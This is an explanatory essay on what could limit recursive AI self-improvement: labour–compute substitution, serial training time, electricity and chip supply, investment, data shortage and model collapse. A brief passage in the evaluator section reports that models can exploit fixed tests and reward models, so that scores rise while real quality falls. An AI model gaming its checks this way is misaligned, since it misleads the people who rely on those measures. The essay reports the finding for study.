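The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per worker. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for a shortage of chips with more labour. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour makes up for the shortage only up to a limit.

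Suppose C stays at 1 while L rises from 1 to 100. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(C × L), which gives 10.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
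| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

The result also depends on the weight given to each input. A laboratory that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its effect on output, so its spending shares indicate the weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With σ = 1 and a weight of one third on labour, 100 times the labour yields only 4.6 times the research effort. Kwa notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives labour a weight of 0.55. With that weight, the same increase in labour yields 12.6 times the research effort.

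The returns to research, r, needed for a runaway based on software alone also depend on the elasticity, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the condition for each case in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, as in the growth model without experiments. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2, because only half of the research effort grows with the number of AI researchers. If σ is below 1, growth can't run away unless ideas get easier to find as research advances. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed staff of human researchers could also set off a runaway, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

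But ruling out a runaway does not rule out a large speed-up. With equal weights and σ below 1, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most

2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

This ceiling is 2 when the elasticity, σ, is 0.5 and 512 when σ is 0.9. A laboratory with an elasticity just below 1 could therefore speed up its research greatly before a shortage of experiments prevented further gains.

### Two opposite estimates from the same data

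Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the laboratories responded by buying a lot more computing power per employee, σ is high.

The main version of the model treats computing power as the input and gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so labour is a good substitute. The other version counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a laboratory can run, and gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

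An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, frontier models grow to need 100 times as much of it, and laboratories end up with 30 times as much per employee. Computing power per employee has then grown by a larger factor than its price has fallen, which implies an elasticity of about 1.5. But a frontier-sized experiment now costs 10 times as much relative to wages, and the number a laboratory can run per employee has fallen by a smaller factor, to 30% of its earlier level, which implies an elasticity of about 0.5.

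The two versions make extreme assumptions about how large experiments need to be. The first assumes that experiments can stay the same size as frontier models grow, while the second assumes that they have to grow in step with those models. The truth is probably in between, since researchers learn from small models but also test their best ideas on larger ones.

Whitfill and Wu say their data are better for the first version, but they also identify a strong reason to doubt it. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely. Other choices also affect the first version's estimate. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers σ to 1.49, and calculating the price of computing power differently lowers it to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold.

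The second version has a worse data problem. Nobody outside the companies knew how much computing power each had used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory could run constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of their equation, so part of the very close fit is automatic. Both versions rely on 27 yearly observations of four companies, with headcounts that do not separate researchers from other staff.

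Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these results inconclusive in September 2026 and listed no later estimate. A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves out limits on computing power for experiments. Kwa infers an elasticity of at least 0.5 from Anthropic's coding figures, but this is the elasticity of substitution between coding and a researcher's other work, so it doesn't measure how easily experiments can be replaced.

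Giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power would provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost nothing but doubling both would add a lot, labour and computing power are strong complements.

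### Getting more from the same chips

People who doubt that experiments will be a bottleneck expect AI researchers to learn more from each unit of computing power. The simplest way is to run smaller experiments. If researchers can reliably predict a frontier model's behaviour from a model trained with a thousandth of the computation, the computing power for one frontier run is enough for 1,000 useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this ratio as fixed. If an AI could make the same predictions from models trained with a tenth of that computation, it could run ten times as many experiments on the same chips.

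Testing ideas on small models works only if the findings hold for large ones, and often they don't. Hans Gundlach and others, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimate that three years of gains in pretraining efficiency add up to almost 16-fold for frontier models and 3.4-fold for small ones. Researchers who tested the methods behind these gains only on small models would have missed most of the benefit and might have rejected some of the best ideas. Small tests can also overstate a method's benefit. For example, Anthropic's agents succeeded at supervising a strong model with a weak one, but the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

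A more hopeful interpretation of Gundlach's finding is that laboratories may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work for models of the size they already have. Nobody has seen this happen at the leading laboratories, because their computing power keeps growing. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

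Choosing experiments better would also help. Suppose one experiment in ten leads to an improvement. An AI with better judgement might raise that to three in ten, tripling the number of improvements from the same chips, but even perfect judgement could only increase the number tenfold. OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests a similar limit. If the company had known in advance exactly which models to train, and had needed to run nothing else, it could have saved about 90% of its R&D compute.

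Companies behind the frontier can see which ideas worked for others, so they offer a partial test of whether that knowledge saves computing power. Denain and Wu expected these companies to spend less on exploration and a larger share on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, so knowing what works at the frontier does not always seem to save much. The hard part of judging ideas is predicting which successes in small models will carry over to a large one. When Anthropic's researchers had already chosen a strong next step, its models rarely suggested a better one.

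There is less doubt that preventing bugs would help at large scale, because code that crashes wastes chip time whether the model is large or small. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, partly because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. The Olmo 3 team lost at least one day to instability in a final reinforcement-learning stage that lasted about five days. Agents that prevented such failures would speed up research, but the gain has a limit. If experiments use chips at 20% of their capacity, perfect software could get at most five times as much work from the same chips. In Interconnects, Lambert similarly describes better infrastructure as a fixed gain in the rate and scale of experiments.

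The fourth possibility, training methods that need less computation, has the most room to grow. A method that halves the computation needed for all training lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments of the old size. AlphaEvolve's savings are a small example. But the laboratory will probably also use the method to train a better frontier model with its existing chips. Experiments that match the new frontier then need as much computation as the old ones did, so the laboratory can run no more of them than before, as Whitfill and Wu point out. More efficient methods increase the number of useful experiments only if what researchers learn at the old scale still applies to the new frontier model.

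Efficiency gains could also run out if they depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and any further improvement in A adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. Real algorithms are unlikely to be this dependent on scale, but if AI researchers mostly found methods of this kind, their discoveries would have to wait for larger training runs.

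### Steps that have to happen in order

A laboratory with plenty of chips would still have to wait for results. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from start to evaluation, on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Each pretraining update starts from the weights the previous one produced, and the team could not tune reinforcement learning for the base model until that model was finished. More researchers would not have shortened these stages, but more chips could have shortened some.

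Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 trained for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. If each round of self-improvement needed a new run of that length, a laboratory could complete two to four rounds a year, even if its AI researchers thought instantly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* cites a piece on this kind of limit by Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford and Epoch. According to the title of Trammell's piece, "parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity" even after research is automated.

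Experiments also depend on one another. Suppose a project needs ten experiments of one day each, and each has two possible results that call for different next steps. Running them one at a time takes ten days. A laboratory could finish in one day by simultaneously running every experiment it might need, but that would mean 1,023 experiments instead of ten. More chips can therefore shorten the project, but the number of experiments roughly doubles with each extra step. Good guesses about the likely results would greatly reduce that number, so better judgement saves time as well as computing power.

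Laboratories can also finish training sooner by training smaller models. Epoch AI thinks market pressure is part of the reason OpenAI released GPT-5 without the extra time and computing power that a larger training effort would have needed. When a new method makes training more efficient, a laboratory can likewise use the saving to finish sooner or to train a better model in the same time.

Some rounds of improvement can reuse the same base model. Post-training took about nine days for Olmo 3, including repeated runs of its stages. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce an improved version. A loop that changed only these later stages could repeat many times a year, and agents can already help with much of that work. Changes to the architecture or to pretraining would take longer, because an agent would have to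 wait for a full training run to find out whether a change works at full size.

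## Can electricity, chips and money keep up?

Electricity, chips and money have kept up so far, though the delays are growing. A data centre that uses one gigawatt (GW) can support a training run about four times as large as the largest run with a published estimate. The world generates enough electricity for many more such sites, but connecting them to the grid can take years. Advanced memory chips are also scarce, and companies can no longer pay for all the construction from their own funds. Energy is one of several constraints, and far from the most expensive.

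### From one gigawatt to a training run

A gigawatt is slightly more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study from 2024, has the figures needed to work out how large a model it could train in 100 days:

- **Number of chips.** Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Epoch did the study, needs up to 1,700 watts once servers, networking and cooling are included. One gigawatt runs about 590,000 of them.
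- **Speed.** Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers.
- **Utilisation.** Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At full speed they would have performed about 10²⁶ operations, but the run took 4 × 10²⁵, so the chips achieved about 40% of their maximum. Assume the same here.
- **Time.** 100 days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds.

Multiplying these gives

590,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

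Newer chips do more computing per watt. Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee built by Elon Musk's AI company, should eventually have the computing power of 1.82 million H100s on 1.53 GW, not counting cooling, according to Epoch AI (2026). If cooling and other overheads add 40% to the power needed, a gigawatt used at the same efficiency yields about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Training with 8-bit numbers could double either result.

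The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Musk's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The one-gigawatt site full of H100s would complete some well-known runs in the following times:

| Training run | FLOP | Time at one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 day |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 25 days |
| Epoch's 2024 forecast for 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 27 years |

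The run in the last row would need only about 6 GW with the changes Epoch expected. It expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit training to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long as Llama's.

These times apply only if the whole site is used to train one model, but Epoch AI estimates that AI companies split their power roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users. Training Grok 4 on a third of the site would take 75 days.

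The 100-day run uses 2.4 terawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $210 million at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Epoch gives for US data centres. The site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. If such a site lasts four years, the chips and buildings for a 100-day run at one gigawatt cost about $2.2 billion, about ten times as much as the electricity. Altman has predicted that the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy, but the two are still far apart.

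### Enough electricity, too few connections

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple over the same period. In November 2026 its projection for all data centres was slightly higher, at 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

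Gigawatt-scale data centers already exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for computing hardware alone, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Cooling typically adds 20–40%. About one in five of Epoch's estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order could easily be different. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest Epoch tracks by planned capacity, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

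Even 6 GW for one training run would be only about 1.3% of the 477 GW that US power stations produced on average in 2023. Getting that power to one place by a particular date is harder. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more than those grids can now supply at peak times. Data Centre Magazine's *IEA Warns Grids Must Scale for Data Centre Surge* reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 GW are waiting for grid connections. That figure exaggerates the problem, because developers will not build everything they have proposed.

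A solar or wind farm takes one to five years to build, but the transmission lines can take three to five times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. A solar farm that takes two years could be finished four to eight years before its line. In 2024 Epoch found similar delays in the United States. A transmission line took about ten years, a new power station spent an average of five years in the queue, and a transformer could take up to two years.

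A connection delay postpones growth until someone finishes the line, and companies can sometimes find a way around it. If energy were scarce, by contrast, AI companies would have to outbid other users for it, and every new site would raise the price for all of them.

Many data center developers are trying to generate their own power. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest campuses proposed in 2025 are AI sites of several gigawatts that would run entirely off the grid. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30–70% more capacity than it expects to use, because generators break down and AI chips' power demand fluctuates.

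That extra capacity is affordable. Epoch put the cost of a gas plant without carbon capture at about $900 per kilowatt, and that of H100s at about $17,000 per kilowatt they use. Even a gas plant 70% larger than necessary would therefore cost only about 9% as much as the chips.

The equipment is harder to get than the money. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that generating power on site is necessarily quicker than waiting for a grid connection. Some operators have installed jet engines instead, but turbine blades are also scarce. In August 2026, developers were planning about 180 GW of new US gas plants linked to data centres, nearly as much as the European Union's gas capacity, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. In April, the IEA expected data centres to be using 15–27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030. Even if all of it came from those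 US plans, at most 15% of the planned capacity would be running by then.

Data centres could connect to the grid sooner if their electricity use were flexible. Grids have to be able to meet peak demand, but experts told Epoch in 2024 that data centres use only about 40–50% of their rated capacity on average. The IEA suggests that grid operators offer faster connections to data centres that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. Batteries would help them do this, and AI data centres already need batteries because their servers' demand can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

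### Chips and memory

AI companies also need chips, and chip supply has its own bottlenecks. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, has to package each processor with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to avoid delays. In 2024, Epoch identified packaging and memory as the constraints, because making the processors was comparatively easy. Two million of Nvidia's H100 processors would have used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips.

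Those constraints remain. In April 2026, the IEA reported that high-bandwidth memory had become scarce over the previous six months and would probably stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. By May, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI. In November, the IEA expected shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment to persist for years, and it lowered its outlook for data centres' electricity use because of them. In that outlook, a shortage of chips limits the demand for electricity, which is the reverse of the energy-only claim that electricity limits the use of chips.

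The supply of AI chips is still growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the third-quarter shipments at the equivalent of 2 million H100s. At the power per H100-equivalent planned for Colossus 2, those chips alone would need about 1.7 GW, more than any site operating today can supply.

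This growth in computing power probably can't continue if the IEA's electricity projection is right. Epoch's study found that the energy efficiency of AI chips had improved about 1.28-fold a year since 2010. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency keeps to that trend, the electricity needed roughly doubles every year, a roughly 30-fold increase in five years. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use only three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025.

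Part of the difference may be that newer chips save more power than the old trend implies, since these data centres used only 50% more electricity in 2025. But even at 50% a year, their consumption would grow more than sevenfold by 2030. The IEA's projection therefore implies that growth in computing power will slow considerably, that efficiency will improve much faster, or both.

China is the clearest case of a country that is short of chips but not obviously short of energy, because US export controls prevent it from buying the best AI chips. Ben Pouladian, an investor who writes about AI hardware, describes China as a rival with more electricity than the United States. Yet Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. One site cannot represent a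 whole country, but such a large gap shows how much chips matter. The gap could widen, because TSMC and Samsung reportedly suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers in November because of new US export rules.

Trade restrictions can also slow construction outside China. The IEA warns that advanced power electronics depend on critical minerals from a few producers, notably China. It adds that recent restrictions have covered such minerals and the batteries that smooth AI sites' electricity demand.

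### Whether the money lasts

Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and in April the IEA expected this to rise another 75% in 2026, to at least $700 billion. They spend more than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. The IEA thinks data centres now cost too much for companies to build from their own funds, so construction will depend on what investors expect to earn.

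AI developers' spending on computing is growing even faster. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At a fourfold rate, Anthropic's annual bill would rise from about $40 billion to $640 billion in two years, almost as much as the five technology companies' combined capital spending for 2026. Its spending will soon have to grow more slowly unless AI becomes far more valuable.

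Whether a data centre pays for itself depends heavily on the price of computing power. In early 2026, renting an H100 cost around $2 an hour, according to Todd. The New Carlisle data centre has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. If its owner could rent it all out at that price, the site would earn $12.3 billion a year and spend about $0.8 billion on electricity. If the price stayed the same, it would recover its $35 billion cost in just over three years.

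Rental prices, however, have historically fallen about 30% a year. If that continued, the site would earn only about $32 billion, after paying for electricity, by the time its power cost more than its computing was worth. It would never recover its cost, even if every chip stayed in use and it spent nothing on staff, repairs or interest.

Prices then rose by about 30% in four months. Todd is unsure whether this was a temporary jump, but expects prices to go much higher if AI gets good enough to replace a remote worker. An H100 could run about ten GPT-5-level workers, and he thinks its rental price could eventually approach a typical professional wage of about $50 an hour. The case for investing therefore depends partly on the progress that the investment is meant to produce. If progress is slower than expected, investors may stop funding construction before a power shortage stops it.

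The financial signs are mixed so far. The IEA reports that major model providers' revenue grew fivefold in a year. But a fund that invests in companies renting out AI computing power lost more than 43% of its value in the first eleven months of 2026.

### How Epoch's 2024 forecast has held up

Epoch's study examined electricity, chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delay as signals pass through a model and between chips). It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and electricity would probably be the first constraint, followed by chips. Data centres and chip production have kept pace with that forecast so far, but the evidence on training runs is less complete.

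| Input | Forecast in 2024 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fourfold growth a year, to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, released in 2025 |
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW by 2030 | About 1 GW in 2026; 2.3 GW planned for 2028 |
| Chips in the world | About 100 million H100-equivalents needed for the 2030 run | More than 15 million in January 2026 |
| Latency | Limits runs to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP | Grok 4 was 6,000 times smaller than the lower limit |

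The chip figure comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in early 2028, well before Epoch's forecast would require that many. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by about the end of 2029. Nobody has published an estimate for a run larger than Grok 4's since, so it is unclear whether training compute kept to that trend in 2026.

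The largest sites have grown faster than this table suggests. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Musk's first Colossus site held the record in September 2024, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and Meta's Prometheus held it by May 2026, with the equivalent of 760,000.

Epoch's forecast looks weaker on where the power would come from. Epoch thought that sites of more than about 3 GW would probably have to use the grid, because few US power stations were large enough to supply them and building a new one would take about five years. The campuses planned since then would generate several gigawatts on site. But most of them are still only plans, so Epoch could still be right.

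In April 2025 Epoch AI still considered electricity the most likely obstacle. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that Epoch thought companies could probably get the chips and capital they needed, but would struggle to find enough power. If trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW in June 2030 and cost $200 billion, almost six times as much as New Carlisle. Epoch's *AI in 2030* gave more weight to other obstacles. It concluded that growth could continue until 2030, and listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, chips and energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

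Specialists still disagree about which input matters most. Tom's Hardware calls power grids "the real bottleneck". The IEA gives similar weight to grids, memory, packaging and power equipment. Pichai blames companies' earlier decisions to build too little. Pouladian expects chips, memory and electricity to all stay scarce for several years, though he owns shares in Nvidia and other suppliers that would profit from the shortages.

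The rise in rental prices shows a shortage of working chips, but it doesn't settle the argument because the cause could have been a lack of either memory or power lines. Counting the finished chips that can't be used for lack of power, and the powered buildings with no chips to install, would give better evidence.

Memory is most likely to be the main constraint on AI growth until the end of 2027, since the IEA expects the shortage to last at least that long and many of the data centres due to open by then are already under construction. Grid connections and turbines probably matter more for data centres that companies are planning now and hope to open around 2030. Investors could end the growth at any time by withdrawing their money.

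### What a fixed power supply could still achieve

AI would still progress through better algorithms and chips if its electricity supply stopped growing. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 100 days of training at the one-gigawatt site today would take 33 days next year and 11 the year after, leaving 89 days for something new.

Chips would add to this if the owner kept replacing old ones. Chip efficiency could keep rising for a long time, because today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Even if each H100 operation erased 1,000 bits, the chip would use about 600,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase them.

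How much a freeze would slow progress depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to tenfold, for all stages of development. The table shows how many times effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would double each year. If power is frozen, only chips (1.28-fold a year) and algorithms improve. Without a freeze, training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Epoch's estimate for frontier language models since 2020.

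| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Doublings a year with frozen power | Doublings a year on the current trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 3-fold | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.7 | 5.6 |

In the middle row, a permanent freeze on power cuts the pace roughly in half, from nearly four doublings a year. That would be a severe slowdown, but effective computation would still grow almost fourfold annually. In the bottom row, progress with frozen power is almost as fast as the current trend in the middle row. Uncertainty about algorithms therefore matters as much to the energy-only claim as uncertainty about the electricity supply.

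A freeze would probably have a larger effect than the table suggests. Algorithmic efficiency would also grow more slowly during a freeze, because some methods save computation only in very large training runs and researchers need computing power to find new methods.

Efficiency is improving even faster for running models than for training them. Epoch finds that the cost of a fixed level of language model performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Epoch also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew only 2.6-fold. A laboratory with a fixed power supply could therefore run many more AI researchers each year, but their experiments would still need computing power.

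These savings have not reduced total electricity demand because people have used them to do more demanding work. Reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Pouladian regards whether demand will keep rising faster than costs fall as the main uncertainty in his own argument. He expects it to do so for several years, but accepts that physical limits would matter much less if a self-improving system cut costs faster than it increased demand. In one industry test he cites, engineers got 2.7 times as much work out of the same chips by improving only the software.

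## Can AI systems get the data and judge the results?

AI systems can probably get enough data to keep improving, though a shortage could slow them down and delay when they match human researchers. Judging the results is harder. Agents do well at research that a program can score, but much worse when they have to decide for themselves whether a result is good or a question is worth pursuing. More electricity would not help with either problem, but better training might.

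### Data that nobody has written yet

Barnett names data as one of the main obstacles to recursive self-improvement. Forethought examined that objection in September 2026, for a scenario in which better software drives runaway improvement while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. It considered three kinds of shortage: too little data of a familiar kind, data that shows only mediocre work, and no data at all on some skill.

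Forethought doesn't expect the amount of data to be a serious problem. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation and less data, so this kind of progress doesn't need ever more data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

Improving the quality of the data is harder. Developers now do this mostly by drawing on existing human skills. They filter out bad text, pay experts to demonstrate their work and build practice tasks from existing software. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they can't improve by copying them. A model can still produce better data than it learned from by thinking for longer about each example or by practising on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. But this uses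 scarce computing power, so Forethought expects progress to slow as models pass the level of the best people.

This could also affect the returns to research, r. Forethought thinks much of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency may have come from better data. If so, past growth overstates how fast software will improve once better data is harder to make. But the data in many fields is already close to the level of the best experts. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

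New inventions create the third kind of shortage. Language models learned about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. If AI researchers invent a replacement, there will be almost no training data about it. Today's models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes, so adding one paper to the training data wouldn't teach them much. The first AI systems to match human researchers could therefore fall behind again as soon as they invented something important. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". A company could address it by generating many worked examples, or by finding training methods that need fewer.

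Forethought argues that these problems would slow a runaway without preventing it, because they affect every step about equally. Suppose the first step beyond human level would take four months and the next would take one. If the lack of human data makes both 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half. The second step is still four times as fast as the first. More generally, if the first step takes a time T, each step takes a times as long as the one before (with a below 1), and the data problem multiplies every step by k, the total time is

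k × T / (1 − a).

A constant k makes the process longer but leaves a unchanged. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

But k might not be constant, because new techniques could become harder to learn as they get further from anything people have written about. In Forethought's example, the handicap would have to grow fourfold from one step to the next to cancel the acceleration. But in the growth model with λ = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so a handicap that grew by 15% each time would be enough. A data shortage could therefore stop a weak acceleration more easily than a strong one.

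The strongest objection to Forethought's argument is that it assumes AI systems that already match human researchers. Forethought concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the arrival of such systems. Examples of code are plentiful, but there is much less data on how a good researcher decides what to try. If training AI systems on one kind of research task doesn't help them much with others, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

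A reader's comment on the article adds that good judgement about a new method has to come from few examples, because few exist. Progress on a fixed supply of chips might therefore be unable to accelerate until models learn about as efficiently as people do. Forethought argues that AI systems could match people overall through speed and numbers, while people kept doing the parts of research with little data. That is plausible, but by Amdahl's law those people would limit the pace of research.

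Even so, a data shortage could be overcome if models learned more from less data. People can learn a new field from some books and practice, so it is possible to learn from far less data than today's models need. It is less clear that developers are getting closer to this, since Forethought itself is unsure how much more data-efficient the training of language models has become.

### Learning from a model's own output

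AI systems that run out of human data would have to write more of their own, and training on it can make a model worse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and others reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of their data and eventually degenerate. Researchers call this model collapse.

When a model is trained on another model's output, rare information can disappear by chance alone. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case the successor never learns about it and can't pass it on.

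The same thing happens to a bell curve if you fit it to 100 data points by maximum likelihood, draw 100 new points from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to those, and keep repeating. Each round keeps on average 99% of the previous round's variance, a measure of spread, so only about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds. But if ten of the 100 points in every round are new real data, the average variance settles at about 95% of the original.

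Keeping real data in the mix therefore prevents much of the collapse. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a theory in which real data, documents retrieved from outside and rewards for variety all work by replacing the variety that the loop uses up. The survey also reviews a theoretical result by Hector Zenil, which implies that a loop degenerates if the share of outside information falls towards zero. No laboratory has to run such a loop, but nobody has established how much outside information a loop needs.

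Real data can help prevent collapse, but a model that avoids collapse may still stop improving. In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Elvis Dohmatob and others that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from producing better models.

For a model to improve, its synthetic data usually has to contain something it didn't already know. An outside check can add that information. For example, if a model writes ten solutions and a test keeps only the two correct ones, the remaining data shows which solutions work. R-Zero used a majority vote instead of an outside check, and performance eventually fell.

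Newer research treats collapse mostly as an engineering problem. One study in the survey finds that a model can train on problems it sets itself without collapsing if developers control which examples enter the training data and tie the rewards to something real. Another traces the collapse of self-trained reasoning models to unbalanced data and overthinking, and finds that both can be fixed. One model even got better at writing code without a check, by training on samples of its own output that no test or teacher had selected, though nobody knows how far such gains can go.

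### From proof checkers to self-assessment

If checks are what make a model's own output useful, progress depends on how good the checks are. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from the most to the least reliable:

| Evaluator | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or type system | Never accepts a result that breaks its rules | Few research claims can take this form |
| Tests, compilers and benchmarks | Show what a program really does | Wrong code can pass, and models can exploit a fixed test |
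| Learned reward model or AI judge | Can score work that no program can check | Only as good as the judge, and training can exploit its errors |
| A model's confidence in its own work | Costs almost nothing | Repeats the model's own mistakes |

Self-improvement has reportedly gone furthest where the evaluator is most reliable. AlphaEvolve, for instance, relied on programs it could run and measure. AI judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but they favour longer answers and answers like their own. Training against a learned reward model works at first, but if it goes on too long, the score keeps rising while the real quality falls.

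The survey also describes an experiment on the least reliable kind of evaluator. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount they changed each round fell by 55%, and they mostly reworded what they had written. A single outside check in the third round restarted their progress.

A model that grades its own work is likely to approve its own mistakes. Another study in the survey found that when a model's reward depends on its confidence, training mainly reinforces the errors the model is most sure about.

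Chen and colleagues call the link between reliable evaluators and larger gains a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Code and mathematics have the best evaluators, but they also have plenty of training data and cheap experiments, which might explain the larger gains instead. A better test would keep the task the same and change only the evaluator. The ten-round experiment did roughly this, and its result supports the claim that reliable evaluators lead to larger gains.

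### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

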